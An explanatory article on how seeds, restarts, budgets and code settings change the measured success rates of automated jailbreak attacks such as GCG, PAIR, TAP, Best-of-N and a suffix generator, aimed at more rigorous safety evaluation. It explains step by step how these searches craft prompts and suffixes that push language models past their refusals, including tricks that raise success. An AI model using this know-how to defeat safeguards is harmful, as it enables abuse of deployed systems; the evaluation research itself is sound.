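# How random seeds and restarts change the measured success of automated jailbreak attacks

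## What an attack success rate measures and what a seed changes

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway, and an automated jailbreak attack is a program that searches for such prompts. Researchers usually report the result as an attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of test requests on which the attack succeeded. They use it to rank attacks, compare models and argue that a defence works. Because the search involves random choices, running the same program against the same model again can produce a different ASR. Allowing the program more attempts also tends to raise the ASR.

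### One evaluation, from request to percentage

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) prints the stored record of one attack. The request, one of 100 in the benchmark's test set, is for a phishing email that tricks people into giving away their login details. The target model (the language model under attack) is Vicuna-13B, an open-weight chat model. The attack is PAIR, in which a second language model, the attacker model, writes a prompt and revises it based on the target's answer. The record contains 30 queries to Vicuna, with the jailbreak at the fifth. Vicuna's response opens like a finished phishing email. A judge, which can be a classifier, model or person, decides whether a response counts as a success. This benchmark uses the language model Llama-3-70B with a written instruction, and it classified the email as a success. PAIR succeeded on 69 of the 100 requests,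 so its attack success rate (ASR) on Vicuna is 69%.

Each response that goes to the judge is an attempt. One complete execution of PAIR on the phishing request is an attack run. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. It fixes the run's random choices, so with the same seed and otherwise identical conditions, the attacker model would write the same prompts again. If the evaluators ran PAIR on the phishing request a second time with a new seed, and counted the request as broken when either run succeeded, the second run would be a restart.

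The budget is the number of restarts, attempts or search steps, or the amount of computation, that the attacker may use on a request. Chao and colleagues gave PAIR 30 parallel streams of prompts with at most three rounds each, which caps a run at 90 attempts. The streams all belong to one attack run, so they are not restarts. The printed record has no field for a seed, and it doesn't show whether another run would have needed five queries or fifty, or would have failed.

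An ASR is the fraction of goals that the attacker reaches, although its name suggests the fraction of attacks that succeed, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The phishing request counts once, whether one of its attempts succeeded or all of them did. They also treat the target as a model together with its configuration, which includes the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's text), the maximum length of a response and the method of choosing words. An ASR applies to that specific combination of model and configuration, and changing any part of it may change the ASR.

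Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, so that the model cannot supply it even when it does not refuse. Evaluators test unlearning with the same attacks because an ordinary question cannot show whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed. A search for prompts may recover suppressed knowledge.

### Where chance enters

Chance affects the search for a prompt, the target model's response, and the judge's verdict in this procedure. The discussion below is mainly about the search. In the JailbreakBench configuration, PAIR's attacker model generates text at a temperature of one. Temperature controls how readily a model picks a token (a word or a piece of one) other than the most probable one. At a temperature of one, the attacker model's prompts can differ between runs from the first prompt onwards. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the target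 model's gradients to choose the tokens of a suffix, draws its candidate replacements partly at random.

The target model also adds randomness when it samples its answers. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without an attack, at a temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, their strictest judge labelled no responses as successes. With 100 responses per request, the same judge labelled at least one response as a success for half of the requests.

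Most jailbreak research suppresses this variation with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that deployed chatbots sample their answers. A model that appears robust under greedy decoding may therefore still produce harmful text in a significant share of real conversations.

Judges are often language models too, and they can give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) give an invented example with ten responses. Seven are plainly harmful, and the judge marks each of the other three as harmful half of the time. The measured success rate can then range from 70% to 100%, even though the attack and responses stay the same. This source of chance is the easiest to remove. In their experiments, setting the judge's temperature to zero made the success rate after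 ten verdicts equal to the rate after one.

Each of these steps may have its own random number generator, so a statement such as "we used five seeds" can describe quite different experiments. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) covers 876 harmful requests at four temperatures with five seeds each. The requests go to the models unmodified, with no search, so the seeds vary only the target's sampling. Monteuuis and colleagues also use five seeds, but each one starts a new attack run.

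Repetition can also change almost nothing. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes such a fault in its own pipeline. The researchers had collected 100 supposed draws per request from an attack that rewrites the request using a fixed template. The template produced exactly one prompt per request, and the target ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed, so the hundred responses differed only because of numerical noise in the software that served the model. Nothing in the stored outputs revealed the fault, and the researchers noticed it only when they counted distinct prompts. They found one per request, compared with 100 for Best-of-N, an attack that randomly alters the request before every attempt. Conversely, listing a seed does not guarantee identical answers. Nguyen and colleagues list a seed of 0 among their target model's settings, but it cannot have fixed the hundred answers to each request,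 since those answers differed.

Some differences between runs come from the experimental setup rather than chance. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B with several defensible choices of chat template, token filter and number format, and obtained success rates between 71% and 85%. Averaging over more seeds will not remove these differences, because they affect every run with the same settings.

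### One finished prompt or many attempts

Beyer and colleagues distinguish single-trial attacks from many-trial attacks. A single-trial attack optimises a prompt and tests only the final version. GCG, for example, uses 256,000 forward passes (evaluations of the target model) per request at its default settings, after which the target writes one response and the judge gives one verdict. A many-trial attack obtains and judges responses throughout the search, and it succeeds as soon as one passes. PAIR works this way, and Beyer and colleagues count up to 60 responses and 60 verdicts per request.

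A single-trial ASR estimates how often the search's final prompt will work on one use, while a many-trial ASR estimates how often at least one attempt will succeed before the budget runs out. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that compared the two directly. It reported 31% for GCG on Llama 2-13B and 89% for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and concluded that its method was more effective. The GCG figure came from one response per request. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and samples eight responses under each of 49 decoding settings, and a scoring model picks the most promising of these 392 responses for the judge. If each response independently had a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 392 would be 98%. The gap between 31% and 89% could therefore arise even if Generation Exploitation were no more effective than GCG.

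GCG, too, can be scored on more than one trial. Beyer and colleagues also judged its prompt at each step and counted the attack as a success if the prompt from any step worked. On Llama-2-7B, they got a success rate of 91% after 250 steps. Chao and colleagues, who tested only the final suffix after 500 steps, report 3% for GCG on the same model. The two experiments used different requests, and only Chao and colleagues gave the model a system prompt, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the counting method. But a reader who saw both numbers labeled only "GCG on Llama-2-7B" could not tell why they differ.

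Even the name of a many-trial attack leaves the budget open.

| Attack and source | Work per request | Responses that can count as the success |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, Chao and colleagues | 500 search steps | 1 |
| PAIR, Nguyen and colleagues | 3 streams of up to 3 rounds | 3, the last of each stream |
| PAIR, Beyer and colleagues | up to 60 prompts | up to 60 |
| PAIR, Chao and colleagues | 30 streams of up to 3 rounds | up to 90 |
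| Generation Exploitation, Chouldechova and colleagues | 8 samples under each of 49 settings | 392 |

Such differences can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fixed science-fiction story, with an attack that rewrites the request step by step. On Vicuna-7B, DeepInception had a 32% success rate with one response per request, and the rewriting attack had 64% with five streams of up to five rounds. When the researchers allowed DeepInception five responses and limited the rewriting attack to a single stream of five rounds, DeepInception reached 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. This change reduced the rewriting attack's starting points as well as its attempts, and nobody repeated the complete experiment with other seeds, so the size of the swing is uncertain.

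The better count depends on the attacker. Beyer and colleagues note that sending many cheap prompts, each with a low chance of success, may cost the least, but that a provider can more easily spot a flood of near-identical queries. An attacker who must avoid attention would pay for a single strong prompt. They also warn that the judge may wrongly mark any additional response as a success, which favours attacks with many trials.

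The natural comparison for a many-trial ASR is the bare request with the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a published comparison of jailbreaks and sampled 50 answers to each from Llama 2-7B, with no attack and at the very high temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 attacks in the published comparison had scored 88%, though with a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues also show that many of the 160 requests were hardly harmful to begin with, so the 83% is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is. But it suggests that repeated attempts alone may account for a large part of a many-trial ASR.

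### Re-testing a prompt and re-running the search

Chao and colleagues write that for locally run models the only randomness comes from computations on the graphics processor and is "usually negligible". This applies to testing prompts that an attack has already found, not to the search that finds them. Researchers submit these prompts to JailbreakBench, which sends them to the target model under greedy decoding and passes the responses to the judge. Because the prompts are fixed and sampling is off, little can vary between runs. When they queried some models through an outside hosting service instead, success rates moved by at most 1 to 3 percentage points.

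That does not hold for every target. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical answers in 98.5% of comparisons, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 58.5%.

The PAIR runs behind the stored prompts used an attacker model at a temperature of one, so a new search is random even when the target uses greedy decoding. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) explains that with another seed, PAIR follows a different search trajectory and ends with a different best attack. Re-testing a stored prompt therefore measures how reliable that particular string is, while re-running the search measures how reliable the method is. This distinction matters particularly for claims about defences, because stored prompts that fail against a newly defended model were made for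 a different target. Chao and colleagues accordingly treat such a transfer test as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

Monteuuis and colleagues measured both quantities. For the re-test, they kept the prompts that an attack had found and required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. PAIR's success rate fell from 96% to 80%. The decline disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero, so it came from the judge rather than the search. For the re-run, they repeated the searches with five seeds. Success rates for most configurations stayed within 20 percentage points, but those for one, a Best-of-N attack with the larger of two judges, spread over 50. Each rate was based on only ten requests, so a different outcome on a single request changes it by ten points.

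*Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) reports a wide spread in a different unit, the number of findings. An automated search for security failures in GPT-4o-mini, run for 90 seconds with each of five seeds, produced between 0 and 16 findings per configuration. The variation between seeds was larger than the effect of the design choice the experiment was supposed to test. Neither study included GCG, which makes its random choices while optimising tokens and may well produce a different pattern.

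## Where chance enters a gradient-guided suffix search

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which leaves the request intact and improves a suffix one token at a time. Many later attacks reuse its search. The search uses random numbers at only one point, so we can calculate how soon two runs with different seeds diverge.

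### One step of the search

A run starts with an initial suffix, usually 20 exclamation-mark tokens, and a target string, which is the opening the attacker wants the response to have. For the phishing request in the JailbreakBench record, the target string could be "Sure, here is a phishing email". Zou and colleagues chose an opening that repeats the request because a suffix can make "Sure" alone likely without making the response harmful, for example by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

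The search measures its progress with a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the target model gives to the target string. For a prompt x (the request plus the suffix) and a target string with tokens t₁ to tₙ, the loss is

L(x) = −log p(t₁ | x) − log p(t₂ | x, t₁) − … − log p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The lower the loss, the more likely the model is to begin its response with exactly these words. Each search step then has five parts:

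1. The program computes the gradient of the loss at each of the 20 positions. The gradient gives a rough estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how much the loss would fall if that token took the position.
2. For each position, the program shortlists the 256 tokens with the best estimates. Over 20 positions this makes 5,120 possible replacements.
3. The program builds 512 candidate suffixes. For each one it draws a position at random, then draws a token at random from the shortlist for that position, and puts the token there.
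4. The program runs the target model on all 512 candidates and computes their exact losses.
5. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix.

Only part 3 uses random numbers. A run usually has 500 steps. With 512 candidates per step, that makes the 256,000 forward passes that Beyer and colleagues count, plus 500 backward passes for the gradients. Each candidate needs one random draw for the position and one for the token, so the run makes 512,000 draws.

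Versions of GCG differ. In Zou and colleagues' published algorithm, the best of the 512 candidates replaces the current suffix even if this raises the loss. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) describes a version that starts from a random suffix and continues from the lowest-loss suffix found so far. It uses 256 candidates per step and, on Llama-2-7B, 1,000 steps, for the same total of 256,000 evaluations. So a reader told only that someone ran "GCG with three seeds" doesn't know whether the seed also chose the starting suffix.

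The variant that searches for a universal suffix, one that works on many requests, sums the gradients and losses over several requests. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix succeeds on all the earlier ones, so the seed also affects when each request is added.

### How soon two runs diverge

With 512 draws from 5,120 possible replacements, any particular replacement has about a 9.5% chance of being a candidate. A step therefore usually misses the best replacement on its shortlist.

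Suppose two runs attack the same request from the same initial suffix with different seeds. At the first step they compute the same gradient and the same shortlist, but they draw different candidates. If no losses tie, they choose the same replacement only when the best candidate across both batches appears in each of them, which happens about 5% of the time. Otherwise, they start the second step with different suffixes, so their gradients and shortlists differ too. Nothing in the procedure steers the runs back to the same suffix, because each step tries only single-token changes to the current suffix and takes the best one drawn.

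Different search paths can give the same result. Zou and colleagues report that GCG, with a separate suffix for each request, succeeded on 99% of requests on Vicuna-7B and 56% on Llama-2-7B. On Vicuna, almost any path leads to a working suffix, so a new seed can hardly change the ASR. The seed matters most when the chance of success is intermediate.

Two runs with the same seed can diverge as well. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the last digits of a sum depend on the order of the additions. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order when the hardware, the software version or the number of prompts processed together changes. This rarely matters for a finished prompt, which is why Chao and colleagues could call it negligible when they re-tested stored prompts. In a GCG run, however, the program picks the lowest of 512 losses at each of 500 steps.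 If the two best candidates are almost equal at any step, a difference in the last digit can swap them, and the run then follows a different path.

Beyer and colleagues ran their attacks in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose low precision (two to three significant decimal digits) makes near-ties more likely. They warn that their largest experiment may not be exactly reproducible, partly because of unspecified "non-deterministic problems". They do not measure how often rounding changes the path of a GCG run. An evaluator can check this by running one seed twice on the same machine and comparing the suffixes step by step.

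### Why a low loss can still fail

The loss is only a proxy for success, and it can rank two suffixes in the wrong order. In an invented example, the target string has ten tokens. With suffix A, the model gives the first token a probability of 5% and each of the other nine a probability of 99%, for a loss of 3.09. With suffix B, it gives every token a probability of 70%, for a loss of 3.57. GCG would choose A because its loss is lower. But under greedy decoding, B produces the whole target string, since no other token can have a probability above 30% at any position. With A, some other token almost certainly has a probability above 5% at the first position, and it may well be the start of a refusal. The 99% probabilities then don't matter, because they apply only if the output starts with the target's first token.

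Liao and Sun found that when a low-loss suffix failed on Llama-2-7B, the first token of the target string typically had a much higher loss than the later ones. They also plotted the candidate suffixes from a run on one request. Lower-loss suffixes succeeded more often, but some failed, and at every stage of the run many higher-loss suffixes succeeded.

For 30 requests, Liao and Sun then tried every candidate suffix from the search instead of only the one with the lowest loss. The number of successes on Llama-2-7B rose from 6 (20%) to 23 (77%). For each request where the attack succeeded, the search had found more than 12,000 working suffixes on average. Some of the increase may come from judge errors, although Liao and Sun required two automatic checks to agree. Even so, the result suggests that GCG often fails because it picks the wrong suffix when the search has already found one that works.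 Runs from two seeds may therefore end with almost the same loss but differ in whether the suffix they return works.

A suffix can also produce the target string and still fail. Beyer and colleagues note that a model may follow an affirmative opening with a safe response. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) use a separate category for responses that agree to help in the first sentence and refuse in the second.

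The gap is wider when the suffix is tested on a model that the search never used. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on four open models and tested it on others as the run progressed. In the first half of the run, the loss fell steeply and success on the other models rose. In the second half, the loss flattened and success began to fall. They interpreted this as a sign of overfitting. More steps can therefore make an attack worse on other models, which complicates the choice between longer runs and more restarts.

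Evaluators also cannot compare losses between models. Beyer and colleagues measured the loss of a "Sure, here's" opening on a harmless request for a blog post about a software library. Several safety-trained models had extremely high losses, although the losses should have been similar if the opening were equally natural for all models. The researchers suspect that those models' training data contained similar openings. GCG may then fail on such a model because of the target string rather than because no suffix works, which matters when GCG is used to test a defence.

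### What a new seed leaves unchanged

With the default initial suffix, every restart begins with the same shortlist of replacements. The new seed changes only which replacements the program evaluates. The runs soon differ, as the calculation above shows, but a search that changes one token at a time may still tend towards the same kinds of suffix. To find different kinds, a restart may need a new initial suffix as well as a new seed.

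Evidence that the starting point matters comes mainly from attacks that choose it deliberately. Ben-Tov and colleagues replaced the exclamation marks with a handwritten instruction urging the model to begin by agreeing, and left the loss and the search unchanged. They optimised each suffix on one harmful request, then measured the share of 741 harmful requests on which it succeeded. The new starting point raised this share in most cases, by about as much as a modified loss they had designed for that purpose. The modified loss raised the average share from 11% to 21% on Gemma2-2B and from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B.

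They explain the gain by how the suffix acts inside the model. At the tokens that matter most, those of the chat template just before the response, a strong suffix dominates the information the model gathers from the prompt, and the request contributes almost nothing. Runs that started from the handwritten instruction showed this dominance early and kept more of it to the end than ordinary runs did, so the initial suffix still had an effect after hundreds of steps. But the experiment compared one hand-picked starting point with the default, and it measured how well a suffix carries over to other requests. It doesn't show how much an evaluator would gain on the attacked request by drawing initial suffixes at random.

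Random starting points don't make up for a weak search either. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with two older methods, PEZ and GBDA. They ran each older method from 16 random initial sequences per request and kept the best. On Llama-2-7B, neither older method succeeded on any request, while GCG succeeded on 56% from a single start.

The seed also doesn't determine where the extra tokens go. *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) inserted five tokens at every possible place in each of 50 requests and ran 100 steps of GCG on Llama-2-7B for each place. The end of the prompt, where GCG puts its suffix, never gave the lowest loss. The paper's attack spreads the tokens over several places before the search begins. With 20 tokens and 500 steps, it succeeded on at least 80% of the requests on this model, compared with 52% for ordinary GCG. The same kind of search can therefore succeed on some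 requests where GCG fails if the tokens are placed differently.

Results with universal suffixes support the same conclusion. On Llama-2-7B, Zou and colleagues broke 56% of requests when they ran a separate search for each. A single suffix optimised on 25 requests broke 84% of 100 held-out requests. Liao and Sun's test set of 100 requests included 56 that had withstood every candidate from a search run on that request alone. A universal search produced 257 suffixes that together broke 94 of the 100 requests, and so at least 50 of those 56. Judge errors may account for some of these successes, but probably not for most. A different search may therefore break a request that survives a complete GCG run, even when every candidate from that run is counted.

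### What GCG papers report about seeds

Zou and colleagues ran their universal search on the Vicuna models twice, with different seeds. For the commercial models, they report the success rate of the better suffix, for example 34.3% on GPT-3.5. They do not give the other suffix's result in that comparison, so the difference between the seeds is unknown.

Jeong and colleagues give full results for five seeds, using seed 42 for the main results and adding four more in an appendix. During each search, GPT-4 judged the responses, and the run stopped when it labelled one a success. People checked those successes afterwards. The table of results by seed doesn't name the target model, but its row for seed 42 matches the results for Llama-2-7B elsewhere in the paper.

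| Seed | GCG, checked by people | GCG, GPT-4 only | SlotGCG, checked by people | SlotGCG, GPT-4 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 76% | 82% | 98% |
| 1 | 46% | 78% | 70% | 94% |
| 2 | 68% | 82% | 86% | 96% |
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 84% | 94% |
| 42 | 52% | 66% | 82% | 96% |

Jeong and colleagues describe the additional results as "broadly consistent" with those in the main paper. That is fair for their main claim, since SlotGCG beats GCG by 18 to 38 points with every seed, but less fair as a description of GCG. GCG's human-checked success rate on Llama-2-7B ranges from 44% (22 of the 50 requests) with seed 0 to 68% (34 of 50) with seed 2, with a mean of 54% and a standard deviation of 10 points. Depending on the seed, a researcher who ran only one could have concluded that the model is fairly robust or that GCG breaks it on two requests out of three.

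The choice of seed also affects the size of SlotGCG's lead. As judged by GPT-4, GCG has its lowest success rate of the five seeds with seed 42. SlotGCG leads by 30 points with that seed and by 14 to 22 points with the others. Nothing suggests that anyone picked the seed for this reason, but using a single seed can exaggerate a new method's lead by accident. Some other comparisons in the paper are much closer. On Vicuna-7B, SlotGCG scores 86% and GCG 80%, a difference of three requests, measured with one seed.

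Five totals are also not enough to tell what restarts would achieve. If the five GCG runs mostly broke the same requests, then counting a request as broken when any run succeeded would give little more than the best single run, 68%. If they broke different requests, the combined rate could be as high as 100%. Telling these cases apart requires the outcome of every request under every seed, which would fit in a table of 50 rows and five columns.

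Early stopping makes the spread harder to interpret. When GPT-4 wrongly reports a success, the search ends, and the human check later counts the request as a failure, although the run might have succeeded with more steps. The human check lowered the GCG result by 32 points with seed 0 but only 12 with seed 3. Some of the variation between seeds may therefore come from where the judge made its mistakes, as well as from the random draws in the search.

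Ben-Tov and colleagues used three seeds and reported averages with a ± value. They don't state whether that value is a standard deviation, a standard error or something else. Ordinary GCG suffixes, each optimised on one request, broke 11.2% ± 2.1 of all requests on Gemma2-2B, 2.1% ± 0.5 on Llama-3.1-8B and 35.1% ± 3.1 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. These rates are averages over suffixes from ten different requests, so they vary less than the rates for single suffixes. Most of the suffixes they collected on Gemma2-2B broke more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest broke between 20% and 60%.

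In the same experiment, Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether ten separate GCG runs produced at least one suffix that beat a single suffix optimised on all ten requests together. This happened with none of the three seeds on Gemma2-2B and with all three on Qwen2.5-1.5B. On Llama-3.1-8B it happened with two of the three, so a study with only one seed could have reached either conclusion.

### Code differences that look like seed effects

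When two teams run GCG on the same model and get different results, the cause may be differences in code and settings rather than the seed. Beyer and colleagues found that such differences produced success rates from 71% to 85% on Llama-3.1-8B. They used 100 requests and 250 search steps, and counted success at any step. They started with Meta's recommended chat template (the markup that separates the system prompt, the user's text and the response), a strict filter against suffixes that no user could type, and 16-bit numbers, then changed one setting at a time.

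| Change to the reference setup | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Chat template from the Hugging Face library | 85% |
| Token filter from nanoGCG, a widely used implementation | 78% |
| Characters outside the basic English set allowed in the suffix | 73% |
| 8-bit numbers in place of 16-bit ones | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

Changing only the number format of the reference setup to 8-bit lowers the success rate by 6 points. Beyer and colleagues write that the 8-bit model has a 14% lower success rate, but that figure is relative to the highest result in the table, which also uses another chat template.

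The token filter moved the result by only one point, but gaps in it mean that a run can count as a success even though no user could send its tokens to the model. The filter in nanoGCG turns the suffix into text and back into tokens, and rejects it if the tokens have changed. It doesn't check where the suffix meets the rest of the prompt, where the tokeniser may merge characters from both sides. It also lets through some control tokens that developers added to the tokeniser later.

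The largest effect came from a single whitespace token. Llama 2 begins every response with this token, but the tokeniser does not add it to the target string automatically. If the researcher forgets to insert it, the search optimises for "Sure" at a position where the model is very likely to produce whitespace, and progress is slow. The 91% that Beyer and colleagues reached on Llama-2-7B was with the token, and the same attack reached only 63% without it. They describe this as a reduction of 28%, but it is a fall of 28 percentage points, or 31% in relative terms. Software usually strips this whitespace when it displays a response, so a researcher reading the outputs would not see the error.

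These differences are about as large as the 24-point gap between the best and worst GCG seeds reported by Jeong and colleagues. Neither experiment by Beyer and colleagues reports repeated seeds, so the smaller gaps in the table, such as the 4 points for the character set, could be seed effects. The whitespace result is more secure because it has a clear mechanism and the correct version also reached less than half the loss. The 30-point drop without a system prompt is also hard to attribute to chance.

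Using the same seed in both versions of the code doesn't separate the two causes. A different template or number format changes the losses, and once the search selects a different candidate as a result, the two runs have no more in common than runs with different seeds. To measure a setting's effect, an evaluator has to run several seeds under each version and compare the averages.

For GCG on Llama-2-7B with a separate search for each request, Chao and colleagues report a success rate of 3%, Liao and Sun 20%, Zou and colleagues 56%, and Beyer and colleagues 91%. If the results across seeds from Jeong and colleagues are typical, chance in the search explains only a small part of that range.

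## Where chance enters attacker models and repeated sampling

GCG makes random choices only when it picks candidate replacements for single tokens. The attacks below need no gradients and sample whole prompts, usually from an attacker model, so a new seed can change both the wording and the strategy as early as the first attempt. How much the seed affects the result depends largely on whether the attempts in a run are independent or build on one another.

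### Independent rewordings

Best-of-N has the simplest design. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes a loop that applies a random combination of alterations to the request while keeping it readable, sends the result to the target model and passes the response to a judge. The loop ends when the judge labels a response harmful or after N attempts. Chance enters each attempt through the choice of alterations and, if the target model samples its answers, through the response.

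No attempt uses anything from an earlier one, so the attempts on a given request are independent and have the same chance of success, and their order doesn't matter. This lets the researchers calculate the ASR at smaller budgets by sampling attempts at random, without replacement, from the record of one run. As the budget approaches the length of the record, the samples contain almost the same attempts, so their ASRs vary less. Their spread near the full budget therefore doesn't show how much a run with a new seed would differ.

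### Revision within a stream

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR. One of its streams works as follows:

1. The attacker model samples a prompt, given its conversation so far.
2. The target model answers this prompt without seeing any earlier ones.
3. A judge decides whether the answer is a success. If it is, the stream ends.
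4. Otherwise, the program adds the prompt, the answer and the score to the attacker model's conversation and returns to step 1.

Step 1 is deliberately random, to encourage varied prompts. Step 2 is also random if the target samples its responses, but Chao, Robey and colleagues set the target's temperature to zero.

Attempts within a stream are dependent because the first prompt stays in the attacker model's conversation and influences every later prompt. If the attacker model happens to open with an appeal to authority, its second prompt will probably be a better appeal to authority.

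The way a fixed budget of attempts is divided among streams can change the measured success rate. Suppose the first prompt fixes the approach for the whole stream. Half of the time, the attacker model produces an approach that gives every attempt a 40% chance of success, and half of the time it produces one that never works, so each attempt has a 20% chance overall. Three independent attempts would produce at least one success 49% of the time, but three attempts in one stream would do so only 39% of the time, because half of all streams cannot succeed. With a budget of 90 attempts, a single stream would succeed 50% of the time, whereas 30 streams of three attempts would almost always produce at least one success.

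Real attacker models can change their approach, and the feedback may help them, so the true effect could be smaller. But experiments by Chao, Robey and colleagues found an effect in the same direction. The first or second attempt in a stream was the most likely to succeed, and deeper streams brought diminishing returns. Beyond a depth of 50, performance fell because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. They therefore recommend 30 streams of three attempts.

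Streams share the request and the models but no sampled text, so they are independent for a given request. They are not interchangeable, because the program spreads three instructions for the attacker model over them, based on role-playing, logical appeal and authority. On Vicuna-13B, the full attack succeeded on 88 of 100 requests, and the role-playing instruction accounted for 82 of them when the researchers tested each instruction separately. A minority of the streams may therefore produce most of the successes.

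Two results from the same experiments may show how much PAIR varies between runs. With Mixtral as the attacker model and Vicuna-13B as the target, the main result is an 88% success rate, with an average of 10 queries per success. A later comparison lists the default version of PAIR, apparently with the same settings, at 93% and 13 queries. Chao, Robey and colleagues don't explain the difference, which may come from a second run.

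Whether the baseline is 93% or 88% matters for one of their conclusions. When they removed the instruction that makes the attacker model assess its own progress, the success rate was 87%. They compare this with 93% and infer that the assessment helps the search, but the difference from 88% is a single request. Removing the example prompts from the instructions lowered the rate to 76%, which is clearly below both figures.

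### Trees and conversations

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR by letting each line of revision branch. In each round of the attack, called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker model samples four revisions of every surviving prompt. An evaluator model deletes revisions that have drifted off topic. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10, where 10 counts as a success. If there is no success, the program keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts and breaks ties arbitrarily. A run has up to ten rounds and at most 400 queries, although the average was below 30 queries for most target models.

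The evaluator's verdicts affect both the final count and which branches continue, so a chance verdict can remove a prompt whose next revision would have worked. Mehrotra and colleagues used GPT-4 as the evaluator when OpenAI's interface did not allow deterministic sampling, so the pruning was partly random even apart from ties. Branches also compete for the ten places. A prompt with a score of 4 may survive in one run and be dropped in another because the other branches scored higher. The branches of a TAP run are therefore not independent, unlike PAIR's streams, and a researcher who wants independent tries has to restart the whole tree.

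One of the paper's experiments compares branching with 40 very short runs, so it leaves open how 40 full-length restarts would perform. On GPT-4-Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of 50 requests. Mehrotra and colleagues also ran a version without branching 40 times per request and counted a success in any repetition, and this version succeeded on 48%. But it sent the target only 33 queries per request on average. Even if the failed requests accounted for all of these queries, their repetitions would have averaged fewer than two prompts each. The off-topic check probably deleted the only prompt in most repetitions before the attacker model could revise it.

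Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced Crescendo, which spreads the attack over several turns of one conversation and moves gradually from harmless questions towards the harmful request. The target model's context includes its own earlier answers, whereas PAIR sends each prompt in a new conversation. If the target samples its replies, a chance reply early on can therefore affect the rest of the conversation, as can the attacker's wording, so each independent attempt requires a new conversation.

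| Attack | Random draws | Independent attempts on the same request |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | The alteration; the target's answer if it samples | All |
| PAIR | Each prompt; the target's answer if it samples | Those in different streams |
| TAP | Each prompt; the evaluator's verdicts; ties; the target's answer if it samples | Only those in different runs |
| Crescendo | Each message; the target's reply if it samples | Only those in different conversations |

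The judge can add randomness to all four. The entries in the third column determine which tries an evaluator can treat as independent when calculating ASR@k, the expected success rate after k tries.

### Generators with a training seed and a sampling seed

An attacker can also train a model once to write attack prompts and then sample from it with little compute. The training seed determines which model results, because it fixes choices such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples. The sampling seed then determines which prompts that model writes. The same distinction applies to an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, where the training seed also affects which attacks the model tries and is rewarded for.

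*SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) trained a small variational autoencoder on 1,686 suffixes from GCG runs that Ben-Tov and colleagues had released. This network learns to turn each suffix into a point in a space of numbers and to reconstruct the suffix from that point. To attack a request, the program draws 100 random points, turns each into a suffix without using the request, and counts a success if any of the suffixes works.

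Rajput and Subramanyam repeated the attack on Llama-2-13B with five sampling seeds and the same generator. The mean success rate on 100 requests was 98.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

The success rate looks very stable because it is so close to 100% that it has little room to vary. If requests succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation of a rate measured on 100 requests is at most √(p(1 − p)/100), where p is the mean rate. That is 5 points at 50% but only 1.2 points at 98.6%. The observed 1.1 is therefore close to the largest value that independent chance could produce at this mean, and it is weak evidence of how much the attack would vary on a harder target.

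The headline result for the same attack and target is 96%, which Rajput and Subramanyam place at the lower end of the distribution. It cannot be one of the five runs, because five runs with a mean of 98.6% that included a 96% result would have a standard deviation of at least 1.3 points. If the headline run used the same generator, adding it as a sixth run raises the standard deviation to about 1.5 points.

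They chose Llama-2-13B because their attack had already reached 100% on the other two open models in the main comparison. A smaller budget would have left more room for the success rate to vary between seeds. With 15 suffixes per request instead of 100, the attack succeeded on 48% of requests, and with 25 it succeeded on 73%. Running five seeds at either budget would have been more informative and taken less compute. GPT-4o, where the attack reached 45%, would also have left room for variation, but each extra seed there meant 10,000 paid responses.

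All five runs used one generator, so the effect of the training seed remains unmeasured. It could be considerable, since Rajput and Subramanyam list sensitivity to "training dynamics" among the limitations of this kind of network. To measure it, an evaluator would train several generators with different seeds, sample from each several times and compare the generators' averages. Sampling only once from each would mix variation from training with variation from sampling.

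One of their main claims, that the generator improves on the examples it learned from, needs this test. On GPT-4o, the generator's suffixes succeeded on 45% of requests, while 100 suffixes per request drawn directly from the training data succeeded on 32%. Each figure appears to come from one run, and the 95% intervals overlap (36% to 55% and 24% to 42%). Another training seed might have produced a generator with no advantage.

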